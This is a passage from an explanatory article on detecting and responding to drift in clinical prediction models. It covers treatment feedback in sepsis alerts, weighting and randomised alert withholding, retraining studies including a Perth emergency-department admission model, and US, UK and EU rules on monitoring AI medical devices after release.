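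The first is conditional exchangeability, which requires that among patients with the same predicted risk and other recorded characteristics, the treatment decision be unrelated to how the patient would have fared without treatment. Suppose half of the 100 flagged patients have mottled skin, a sign of poor circulation that the model does not receive. Without treatment, their risk is 60% and the other half's is 20%, so the average is 40%, as the model predicts. Clinicians treat 80% of the first group and 20% of the second. That leaves 50 untreated patients, 10 with mottled skin and 40 without. They have 14 events, a rate of 28%, so the correct prediction of 40% looks too high.

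The second assumption allows this gap of 12 percentage points as long as it stays constant. If the risk without treatment rose from 40% to 50% and the rate among untreated patients rose from 28% to 38%, the monitor would measure the change correctly. But if clinicians started to treat everyone with mottled skin, the rate among untreated patients would fall to 20% even though nobody's risk had changed. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues simulated clinicians who changed how they used an unrecorded sign at the same time as risk changed, and the chance of detecting the change in risk dropped by 30%.

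Clinicians may ignore an alert because the patient looks well, which violates the first assumption in the same way as the mottled skin. Patients whose alerts were ignored may therefore be a poor comparison group, even though they had high scores and no prompt response. In the TREWS figures, 11% of alerts had no evaluation.

Monitoring untreated patients exposes nobody to extra risk, but it can be slow. By the standard formula for two proportions, detecting a rise in untreated risk from 40% to 50% takes about 390 untreated patients from each period. If clinicians treat 90% of flagged patients, the hospital needs 3,900 flagged patients per period. In the simulations, heavy reliance on the model had little effect on detection time when risk changed across the whole range of scores, but it caused long delays when the change was concentrated in high-risk patients, whom a faulty model can harm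 most.

The researchers tried the method on 2,434 surgical patients at the University of California, San Francisco, with a model that predicted nausea after anaesthesia. They counted patients who had received fewer than two anti-nausea drugs as untreated. The monitor raised an alarm in late 2020 and placed the start of the change around May. The department had changed its drug policy, the pandemic had altered the mix of patients, and infection may have affected patients' health. The alarm could not show which of these caused the change.

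### Accounting for the treatment each patient received

If the hospital records the signs that guide treatment, it can correct for them with inverse propensity weighting, which weights each untreated patient by the inverse of their probability of going untreated. In the example, each of the 10 untreated patients with mottled skin counts as five patients, and each of the other 40 counts as 1.25. The 14 events then become 6 × 5 + 8 × 1.25 = 40 out of 100, which is the correct untreated risk.

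Weighting loses information. By the usual formula for effective sample size, these 50 weighted patients provide only about as much information as 32 unweighted ones. Weighting also requires positivity, meaning that every kind of patient has some chance of going untreated. If clinicians treat everyone with mottled skin, no weight can recover those patients' untreated risk. A more accurate model makes positivity more likely to fail, because clinicians have more reason to follow it.

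*Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) compares weighting with checking the prediction for the treatment option each patient received. Its example is a model that predicts the risk of unplanned readmission separately with and without an early follow-up appointment. In the sepsis example, such a model would predict a 40% risk without treatment and 20% with it. Twenty events among 100 treated patients would match the prediction and raise no alarm.

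This method needs no weights and no preliminary study of how clinicians choose treatments, but without randomisation it still assumes conditional exchangeability. In simulations with a sudden rise in risk, it was consistently the most powerful of the methods that accounted for treatment. A monitor that ignored treatment was the fastest when risk rose for all patients but among the slowest in some other cases. However, an alarm from the treatment-specific check may reflect a small subgroup for which the model was never well calibrated.

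Lenert and colleagues likewise recommend modelling treatments together with outcomes, but Ansari and colleagues warn that simply adding treatment as another input can fail. In the mottled-skin example, suppose treatment halves everyone's risk. The 50 treated patients then have 13 events, a rate of 26%, compared with 28% among the untreated. Because clinicians gave the treatment to the sicker patients, a model without the skin finding would estimate that it has almost no effect.

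Ansari and colleagues propose correcting the performance figures instead. Suppose the 100 flagged patients are part of a group of 1,000, and that nobody received the treatment before the model arrived. Treatment lowers the risk of the 10% who receive it by 20 percentage points, so the model lowers the overall event rate by 2 points. The share of alerts that would have been correct without treatment is then

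20% + 2%/10% = 40%

The correction requires a good outside estimate of the treatment's effect. If the hospital believed the effect was 15 points, it would calculate 35% and might report a decline that had not happened. The method also assumes that the model influences care only through alerts. It handles one prediction per patient, so it does not yet suit a model that updates each patient's risk every hour.

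In simulations with a million patients, the corrected figures closely followed the true ones, while the uncorrected estimate of the share of alerts that were correct had a relative error of about 65%. But the simulated clinicians ignored any information that the model lacked, so the simulations did not test the problem that mottled skin illustrates, which is probably the most serious one on a real ward.

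All these methods depend on knowing which patients received which alerts and treatments. In Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, Vaid recommends that health systems track the people affected by predictions. For a sepsis model, that would mean storing each score, whether staff saw an alert, how they responded and when treatment began.

### Withholding some alerts at random

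Randomisation removes the need to know why clinicians treat some patients and not others. If a hospital hides a random tenth of its alerts, the patients whose alerts are hidden will on average resemble those whose alerts are shown, including in signs such as mottled skin. Their outcomes show the risk under ordinary care without an alert, which is usually what the model was built to predict. The comparison still requires that staff don't learn of the hidden alerts, and that using the model hasn't changed how they treat patients when they see no alert.

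If the hospital hides a tenth of alerts, it again needs about 3,900 alerts per period to detect a rise from 40% to 50%. TREWS raised about 1,300 alerts a month across its five hospitals, so each period would have to last about three months, even if every flagged patient had a similar score.

The ethical harm of withholding alerts depends on how well they work. In the worked example, hiding 390 alerts would allow about 78 cases of septic shock that treatment would have prevented. Ansari and colleagues object that withholding alerts becomes harder to justify once staff rely on the model and its use is the standard of care. This objection is weaker where nobody has shown that the alerts help, and randomising them in those settings would also measure their benefit.

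Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues randomised the treatment itself in their simulations, while favouring the option the model recommended. That may be acceptable for a follow-up appointment but not for antibiotics in a patient who appears septic. Randomisation sped up detection when risk changed under the option that clinicians seldom chose, but slowed it when risk changed under the usual option, because fewer patients then received that option. A hospital could limit the harm by hiding only alerts just above the threshold, where the benefit of treatment is least certain, but it would learn nothing about changes among its highest-risk patients.

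## When to retrain: simulated sepsis drift, a Perth emergency department and update rules

Retraining can undo an alert's benefit when the outcomes used for retraining reflect treatment that the alert caused. Even without that feedback, retraining can help or harm. Researchers tested this for sepsis models in an early study, posted as a medRxiv preprint in 2022. They used 112,972 encounters at four hospitals from January 2018 to January 2022 and simulated a major event, virtual drift and real concept change.

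The researchers compared locked and retrained versions of a recurrent neural network and of XGBoost, a form of gradient-boosted trees. Both models used the previous 48 hours of vital signs and laboratory results to predict sepsis 24 hours ahead. At each update, the researchers retrained XGBoost from scratch on all the old and new data, but adjusted only the final layers of the neural network, using the latest batch alone. The table gives the XGBoost results at the last step of each simulation.

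| Situation | How the researchers simulated it | Encounters per update | AUROC, locked | AUROC, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major event | Locked the model in July 2020, during the pandemic | 6,000 | 0.811 | 0.868 |
| Virtual drift | Locked it in January 2021 and kept the same definition of sepsis | 4,000 | 0.853 | 0.874 |
| Real concept change | Locked it in January 2021 and changed the definition of sepsis | 4,000 | 0.852 | 0.877 |

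The researchers created a known type of drift only in the last row. For virtual drift, they kept the definition of sepsis fixed and assumed that any remaining change was in the inputs. But sepsis was substantially more common than in the training data, and a new virus or treatment can change the risk associated with the same readings even when the definition is fixed. The first row therefore probably describes mixed drift, and the second may as well.

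### Retraining after a change of definition

The researchers created real concept change by training the locked model on Sepsis-1, a definition based mainly on signs of inflammation, and testing it on Sepsis-3, which requires organ failure. They had to approximate Sepsis-3 because their data lacked a standard measure of consciousness.

The researchers first retrained the model on a mixture of old cases labelled by Sepsis-1 and new cases labelled by Sepsis-3. For most of the simulation, the retrained model performed worse than the locked one. New cases made up only about 5% of the data after the first update and 30% after the last, so most labels still followed the old definition. Dropping the oldest cases as new ones arrived did not help. Retraining worked only when they relabelled every old case by the new definition, which gave the 0.877 in the table.

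Relabelling is possible because the old records still show which patients had organ failure. A hospital can't relabel old records after a new treatment arrives, since nobody knows which earlier patients the treatment would have saved. The hospital then has to wait for new outcomes or give the old ones less weight.

AUROC can miss a change in what the label means. The last two rows of the table cover the same later patients. The model trained on the wrong definition scored 0.852 on them and the model trained on the right one scored 0.853, so deliberately changing the label had almost no effect on AUROC. The gains from retraining were also similar, at 0.025 and 0.021, and a hospital could not have used them alone to tell the two simulations apart.

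The gains do not seem to come from extra data, because the results barely changed when the researchers dropped old encounters as they added new ones. The neural network did less well. In the virtual-drift simulation, updating it improved calibration but lowered AUROC, perhaps because adjusting the final layers was not enough.

The researchers concluded that updating sepsis models every couple of months, or after several thousand patients, is probably adequate. They tested only one batch size in each simulation and chose the 6,000 arbitrarily, so the results do not show that less frequent updates would be worse. They also argued that gradual real concept change is unlikely in sepsis because experts seldom revise the definition. But new strains, new treatments and the alerts themselves can also change P(Y|X).

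Later work has filled some of these gaps. Oda's benchmark changed the inputs and the rule separately, so the type of drift was known. The Toronto researchers tested updates triggered by a drift alarm, and a study from Perth, Western Australia, compared two retraining schedules over six years.

### Six years of emergency visits in Perth

In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026) used every visit to the emergency department of a medium-sized Perth hospital from 2016 to 2023. Their XGBoost model predicted whether a patient would be admitted, using only what the triage nurse recorded on arrival: age, sex, suburb, urgency, main complaint, time since the last visit and the last admission, and any vital signs in the nurse's notes. They developed it on 133,814 visits from 2016 and 2017 and tested it on 455,496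 from 2018 to 2023, one quarter at a time. As in Toronto, they replayed past records, so no bed manager acted on the predictions.

To measure how far each input had moved, they used the population stability index (PSI). An analyst sorts the input's values into bins and finds the share of patients in each bin in the old data, p, and in the new data, q:

PSI = Σ (q − p) ln(q/p), summed over the bins.

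No term can be negative, because q − p and ln(q/p) always have the same sign. Williams and colleagues count a PSI of 0.1 to 0.25 as moderate drift and anything higher as substantial. In the lactate example, the move from an 80/20 to a 50/50 mix gives 0.141 + 0.275 = 0.416, which is substantial drift on this scale even though nobody's risk has changed. The label shift gives only 0.018, although the outcome rate has nearly doubled. The real concept change gives 0.

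| Input | PSI, 2018–2023 |
|---|---|
| Main complaint | Above 0.25 in all but one quarter |
| Time since last emergency visit | 0.1 to 0.25 in 2018 and 2019, above 0.25 in most quarters after 2020 |
| Urgency (triage category) | Below 0.07 |
| Age | Below 0.02 |
| Heart rate, breathing rate and oxygen level | Below 0.01 |

The two large shifts cannot be explained by chance, which would produce a PSI of only about 0.006 for an input with 100 categories in a quarter of this size, by the usual approximation. Changes in recording might explain part of the shifts. The main complaint shifted early and stayed shifted while age and vital signs hardly moved, as would happen if nurses had started using a different list of complaints. Seasonal illness may also contribute, because each quarter is compared with two full years.

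Williams and colleagues attribute the other large shift to more frequent repeat visits. They entered three years wherever the time since the last visit was blank. If the hospital's computer held only a short history in 2016, fewer patients then would have had an earlier visit on record. Blank entries would have become less common as the records grew, which could make repeat visits look more frequent even if they weren't.

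The researchers also trained a domain classifier to tell 2016–2017 presentations from later ones. Its AUROC was 0.701, compared with 0.65 for the move to an even lactate mix. The classifier did not use admission outcomes, so it cannot show whether similar patients were still equally likely to be admitted.

### What retraining improved

Williams and colleagues compared the locked model with copies that they retrained every quarter or every half-year on all the data so far.

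| | Held-out visits, 2016–2017 | Locked, 2018–2023 | Half-yearly retraining | Quarterly retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.860 | 0.875 | 0.893 | 0.892 |
| Brier score | 0.129 | 0.119 | 0.105 | 0.105 |
| Expected calibration error | 0.012 | 0.047 | 0.026 | 0.028 |
| Average daily bed error | 0.04 | 7.42 | 4.02 | 4.48 |

The expected calibration error is the average gap between predicted and observed rates across bands of patients grouped by predicted risk, with larger bands given more weight. The locked model's error rose from 1.2 to 4.7 percentage points, even as its AUROC improved. As with the VA's kidney-injury models, a hospital that monitored only the AUROC would have missed the problem.

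The bed error compares predicted daily admissions with actual ones. Its lowest quarterly value was 0.47 beds. With about 208 visits a day, even a perfect model would miss by about four beds on a typical day by chance, so overestimates and underestimates must cancel out in this measure. It therefore can't be compared with the average absolute error of 4.0 beds that Williams and colleagues cite from earlier work.

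The bed figure measures net error, so it helps identify the kind of update needed. An error of 7.42 beds in 208 visits is 3.6 percentage points per patient, most of the 4.7-point calibration error. The locked model's error was therefore mainly a general shift in its predictions, either upward or downward, and regularly recalibrating the intercept might have removed much of it.

Recalibration would not have matched retraining on every measure. A uniform error of 3.6 points adds only about 0.0013 to the Brier score, roughly a tenth of the 0.014 reduction from retraining. Most of that reduction came from better distinguishing patients who would be admitted from those who would not. Recalibration might be enough for a bed manager who needs only the daily total, while a doctor who wants to know which patients will be admitted would benefit from retraining. Williams and colleagues did not test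 a model that was recalibrated but not retrained, so this comparison is based on calculation.

Quarterly retraining was no better than half-yearly retraining. In the first and third quarters of each year, both models had been trained on the same data, so the researchers used those quarters to control for differences between the two models. In the other quarters, the quarterly model had been trained on three more months of patient data. The estimated effect on AUROC was 0.0009, with a 95% interval of −0.0017 to 0.0034.

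The growing training set helps to explain this. In early 2022, when Western Australia had its first major COVID-19 wave and performance was at its worst, a new quarter's data made up only about 4% of the training set. Williams and colleagues note that recent shifts may be underrepresented, and suggest testing shorter training windows. Their result shows that adding a little new data sooner makes little difference, but not that a hospital can safely wait six months after a sudden change.

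### Why the Perth gains do not identify the drift

Williams and colleagues use "concept drift" to mean the effect of changing inputs on a model's performance, which is not a type of drift under the definitions used here. They never directly test whether P(Y|X) changed. Their conclusion that covariate drift degraded calibration goes beyond the evidence, because the inputs changed and calibration worsened over the same years, but possibly for separate reasons.

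At least three things could have produced the gains from retraining. The retrained models could learn new ways of recording complaints. They were also trained on more data, and by the last update this was about four times as many presentations as the locked model had. Similar patients may also have become more or less likely to be admitted, which would be real concept change.

The yearly admission rates are weak evidence of real concept change. Between the first and last years of the test, patients became 1.7 years older on average and their triage categories more urgent, which should have raised admissions. Yet the admission rate was between 28.1% and 29.7% from 2019 to 2022, below the 30.7% in the training years. Doctors may have admitted fewer patients with the same readings, perhaps because wards were full, but the shift in complaints could also have lowered the rate. Comparing the average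 prediction for each year with the admission rate would strengthen or remove this evidence, as a similar comparison did for EuroSCORE.

A stronger test would compare admission rates between periods among patients with the same complaint, age and urgency. Retraining on only the latest 133,814 presentations would show how much of the gain came from extra data. Both checks are easy here because the hospital knows within hours whether a patient was admitted, whereas labels for most other clinical models take longer.

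Admissions also depend on staff decisions. If full wards led doctors to send more patients home, a retrained model would correctly forecast fewer admissions, but its forecasts would be a poor guide to how many patients needed a bed.

### Choosing a response

*Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026) is a review by an expert group hosted by the MHRA, the UK's medicines and devices regulator. It recommends choosing a response to drift by considering how fast and how large the drift is, what caused it and whom it could harm. A sudden, large drift in a triage system may call for suspending the system, while a slow, small one may need only closer monitoring and a planned recalibration.

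They also propose a staged diagnosis in which the hospital or manufacturer first checks whether performance has fallen, then looks for changes in patients or measurements, and finally reviews how staff assign labels. They acknowledge that a fall in performance does not identify the type of drift. The first stage also has to include calibration, since AUROC alone can miss a change in risk.

Their categories also differ from the ones used here. They class an unrecorded cause, such as vaccination when the model has no input for it, as covariate drift, even though it can change P(Y|X). A manufacturer's change of alert threshold counts as concept drift in their scheme, but it changes only what staff do with the output, not P(X) or P(Y|X).

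The next table sets out five responses, assuming that staff have already ruled out a fault in the data feed.

| Response | When it fits | Evidence needed | Cost if it is the wrong choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the model | Predicted risks still match outcomes, including in groups that have grown | Recent outcomes by predicted risk and by patient group | Staff act on outdated risks |
| Recalibrate | The odds have shifted by a similar factor for everyone, as under label shift | Recent outcomes across the range of predicted risks | The average looks right while some groups' risks are still wrong |
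| Reweight old cases and refit | The mix has moved within the old data's support and the risks have not changed | Recent inputs, and enough outcomes to confirm that the risks held | The new model repeats outdated risks, or depends on a few heavily weighted patients |
| Retrain on new cases | Risks at given inputs have changed, or new kinds of patient have arrived | Enough recent outcomes, and a record of treatments that alerts prompted | The new model is noisier, or learns the effect of its own alerts |
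| Withdraw | The alerts do more harm than good, or nobody can yet tell | Alert numbers, staff capacity and any sign of harm | Patients lose warnings that were helping |

Withdrawing a model requires the least evidence about the type of drift, so Michigan could pause its sepsis alerts before anyone had diagnosed the drift. Keeping a model in use requires more evidence than the absence of an alarm from a label-free monitor.

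The right response can also depend on the hospital's size. Suppose that after an apparent change, the hospital refits the lactate model's two risks on only 200 recent patients. We can measure the harm of each choice by the average squared error in predicted risk, which is the part of the Brier score that a better model can reduce.

When only the mix has changed, the old model's error is zero and the new model's is about 0.0014, because 200 patients give imprecise estimates. After the real concept change, the old model's error is 0.011 and the new model's is about 0.0019. Retraining therefore gives a lower error on average if the hospital puts the chance of a real change above roughly 13%.

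Retraining looks good here because the model has only two risks to learn. If it instead had to learn a separate risk for each of 40 patient groups, made by dividing each lactate group into 20, the same 200 patients would average five per group, and the new model's error would be about 20 times as large. Even after the real concept change, that error would be about 0.038, over three times the error from keeping the old model.

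Recalibrating the intercept would leave an error of about 0.004, although it is the wrong remedy in principle because the odds in the two lactate groups rose by different factors. It does better than retraining here because 200 patients are enough to estimate one number. A small hospital that has correctly diagnosed real concept change may therefore do best to recalibrate at once and retrain when it has more outcomes.

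Rotalinti and colleagues write that a sudden, large drift rated as high risk would probably trigger an update whatever its cause. Urgency is a poor reason to update before knowing the cause. If the laboratory feed has failed, retraining teaches the model to treat missing results as normal. If alerts have prevented the outcomes, retraining can start the harmful loop described for sepsis. Suspending the model or raising its threshold deals with the emergency and is easier to reverse than an update.

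### When virtual drift justifies retraining

A hospital has reason to retrain its model when the model's predictions on new inputs are wrong. In Oda's benchmark, the predictions were already accurate after virtual drift, so retraining with 2,000 labels gained almost nothing.

One case is a shift towards patients whom the old model grouped too coarsely, such as those with very high lactate in the earlier example. Reweighting the old cases would raise the prediction for the whole high-lactate group from 40% to 50%, the correct new average, without new outcome data. But each patient's risk is either 30% or 70%, so 50% is still wrong for everyone in the group. Refitting on the old data with the exact lactate value as an input would separate the two risk levels. The refitted model would keep working if the mix changed again, so virtual drift here justifies a better model rather than newer data.

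New outcome data are needed when new patients fall outside the support of the old data. A new complaint category at triage puts patients outside it, unless someone can map that category to an old one.

Measurement changes can need a simpler remedy than retraining. Rotalinti and colleagues describe an AI system for breast screening that began to recall three times as many women after a software update to the mammography machines. They class this as covariate drift and say that each software version needed its own decision threshold. Under the definitions used here, the drift may have been mixed, because the same pixel values could correspond to a different risk after the update. Either way, the system did not need to relearn what cancer looks like.

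The hospital can distinguish these cases from harmless virtual drift by checking calibration separately in the groups that have grown. If predictions match outcomes there, it can keep the model, but it should still expect the workload to change. Rotalinti and colleagues note that covariate drift can change how many patients exceed a treatment threshold even when every prediction is sound. In the lactate example, the move to an even mix raises the share of patients with an alert from 20% to 50%.

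### What a US change plan must specify in advance

The manufacturer of a regulated medical device may also need permission to change the model. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve future changes in advance by reviewing a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes described in the plan without a new submission for each one. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) covers these plans for devices that use AI.

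FDA slides on the guidance list three parts:

- a description of modifications, which sets out the planned changes;
- a modification protocol, which sets out how the manufacturer will develop, test and release them;
- an impact assessment, which weighs the effects of making them.

In *Small Change*, a law-firm analysis of the guidance, Baumhardt (2025) explains that a plan should cover a limited number of specific modifications and state the performance each must achieve. Rotalinti and colleagues add that plans include a way to reverse an update that worsens performance.

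A plan suits some kinds of drift better than others. A manufacturer could describe half-yearly retraining on the same inputs, with a fixed test that each new version must pass. Recalibration is even easier to describe because it changes only one or two numbers. But when real concept change comes from an unrecorded cause, the best remedy may be a new input, such as a test for the infection in the earlier lactate example. A new definition of sepsis would change what the model predicts. The manufacturer is less likely to have described either change in advance, and may need a new submission if it hasn't.

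The measure that triggers an update also has to suit the drift. A plan that called for retraining only if the six-year average AUROC fell below its original value would not have triggered retraining of the Perth model, since the average was 0.875 and the original was 0.860. A trigger based on calibration error would have detected the problem. A trigger based on outcomes after treatment could prompt an update because the alerts were working, so a plan for a sepsis model should specify how the manufacturer will account for treatment.

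The FDA has been slower to settle what manufacturers should monitor. In January 2025, it published draft guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported in October 2026 that finalising this guidance was a priority for the following 12 months.

In September 2025, the FDA also asked for practical experience of measuring how AI devices perform in use. The request set no new regulatory expectations, according to Mondaq's *FDA seeks input on real world performance of AI enabled medical devices*. RAPS's *FDA seeks input on evaluating AI-enabled medical devices* reports that the topics included ways to detect changes in both inputs and outputs. If "outputs" means the model's predictions, monitoring only inputs and outputs would miss a pure real concept change. The FDA is also working with the University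 of Maryland on methods to explain why models drift. The project's lead investigator says in the university's *New UMD-FDA Collaboration to Advance Evaluation of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* that knowing the reason may allow "informed adjustments".

### Duties in the UK and the European Union

Under UK device rules, as Rotalinti and colleagues describe them, the developer must provide evidence that a device performs as intended throughout its life. Regulators require the manufacturer to monitor devices continuously and do not usually do so themselves. They enforce this requirement through audits and rules on surveillance after release.

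This division of labour makes it harder to diagnose drift. The manufacturer is responsible for monitoring, but the outcomes are in the hospital's records. Unless the hospital shares them, the manufacturer can monitor only inputs and predictions. It also may not know that the hospital has changed a laboratory code or a testing policy.

In the UK, a deployed model must also comply with data-protection law. The regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, says in guidance cited by Rotalinti and colleagues that a system using personal data must remain statistically accurate after release, and warns that drift can cause unjustified harm. Drift that makes predictions worse for one group of patients could therefore raise a legal problem even if average performance is steady. A hospital would need to check calibration within groups protected by equality law, which requires more recorded patient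 outcomes than one overall check.

The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024. In April 2026, Rotalinti and colleagues expected its requirements to phase in until August 2027 and AI medical devices to count as high-risk systems. Such devices need a conformity assessment before they go on the market, and the companies that provide them and the organisations that use them have continuing duties, including monitoring after release. UK and EU rules require a device to keep working, but nothing in the review suggests that they require anyone to establish whether drift is virtual or real, so the manufacturer is left to find out why a device has stopped working.

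Harvey (2026), in *Sharp focus*, observes that the UK, the EU and the US all moved more of their oversight from approval to real-world use in 2026. Harvey argues that patients will benefit only if regulators enforce this monitoring and somebody pays for it.

### ECRI's work with the FDA

The US has begun a first attempt to monitor AI devices across many hospitals. ECRI (2026), a healthcare safety nonprofit, announced on 3 December that the FDA had awarded it a contract to monitor how AI devices perform in use. *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (Yesil, 2026) describes an advisory group of hospitals, an analysis of 12 months of data from deployed devices, public dashboards and independent evaluation reports. ECRI will recruit hospitals until March 2027, so the dashboards will not be available soon. The contract lets ECRI monitor devices but gives it no power to make a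 manufacturer update or withdraw one.

ECRI has separately extended its network for reporting problems with medical devices to cover AI. Staff reports can reveal a sudden failure quickly, as the Michigan nurses' complaints did, but ward staff are unlikely to notice that patients with a predicted risk of 40% now have an actual risk of 30%.

ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, also says that before hospitals start using a device, they should decide who has the authority to intervene. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) explains that someone must be responsible for overriding the device immediately, suspending it across a unit and deciding when it is safe to use again. The decision to resume use depends most on the type of drift, since a suspended model may need an update first.

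What hospitals submit will determine whether the ECRI data can support that decision. Outcome rates at each level of predicted risk would be more informative than AUROCs or the share of correct alerts, especially alongside records of missing inputs and of treatment after alerts. If hospitals supply no more than twelve months of data, each season will appear only once, and an analyst who sees risks change between July and January will not be able to tell a lasting change from a seasonal one.
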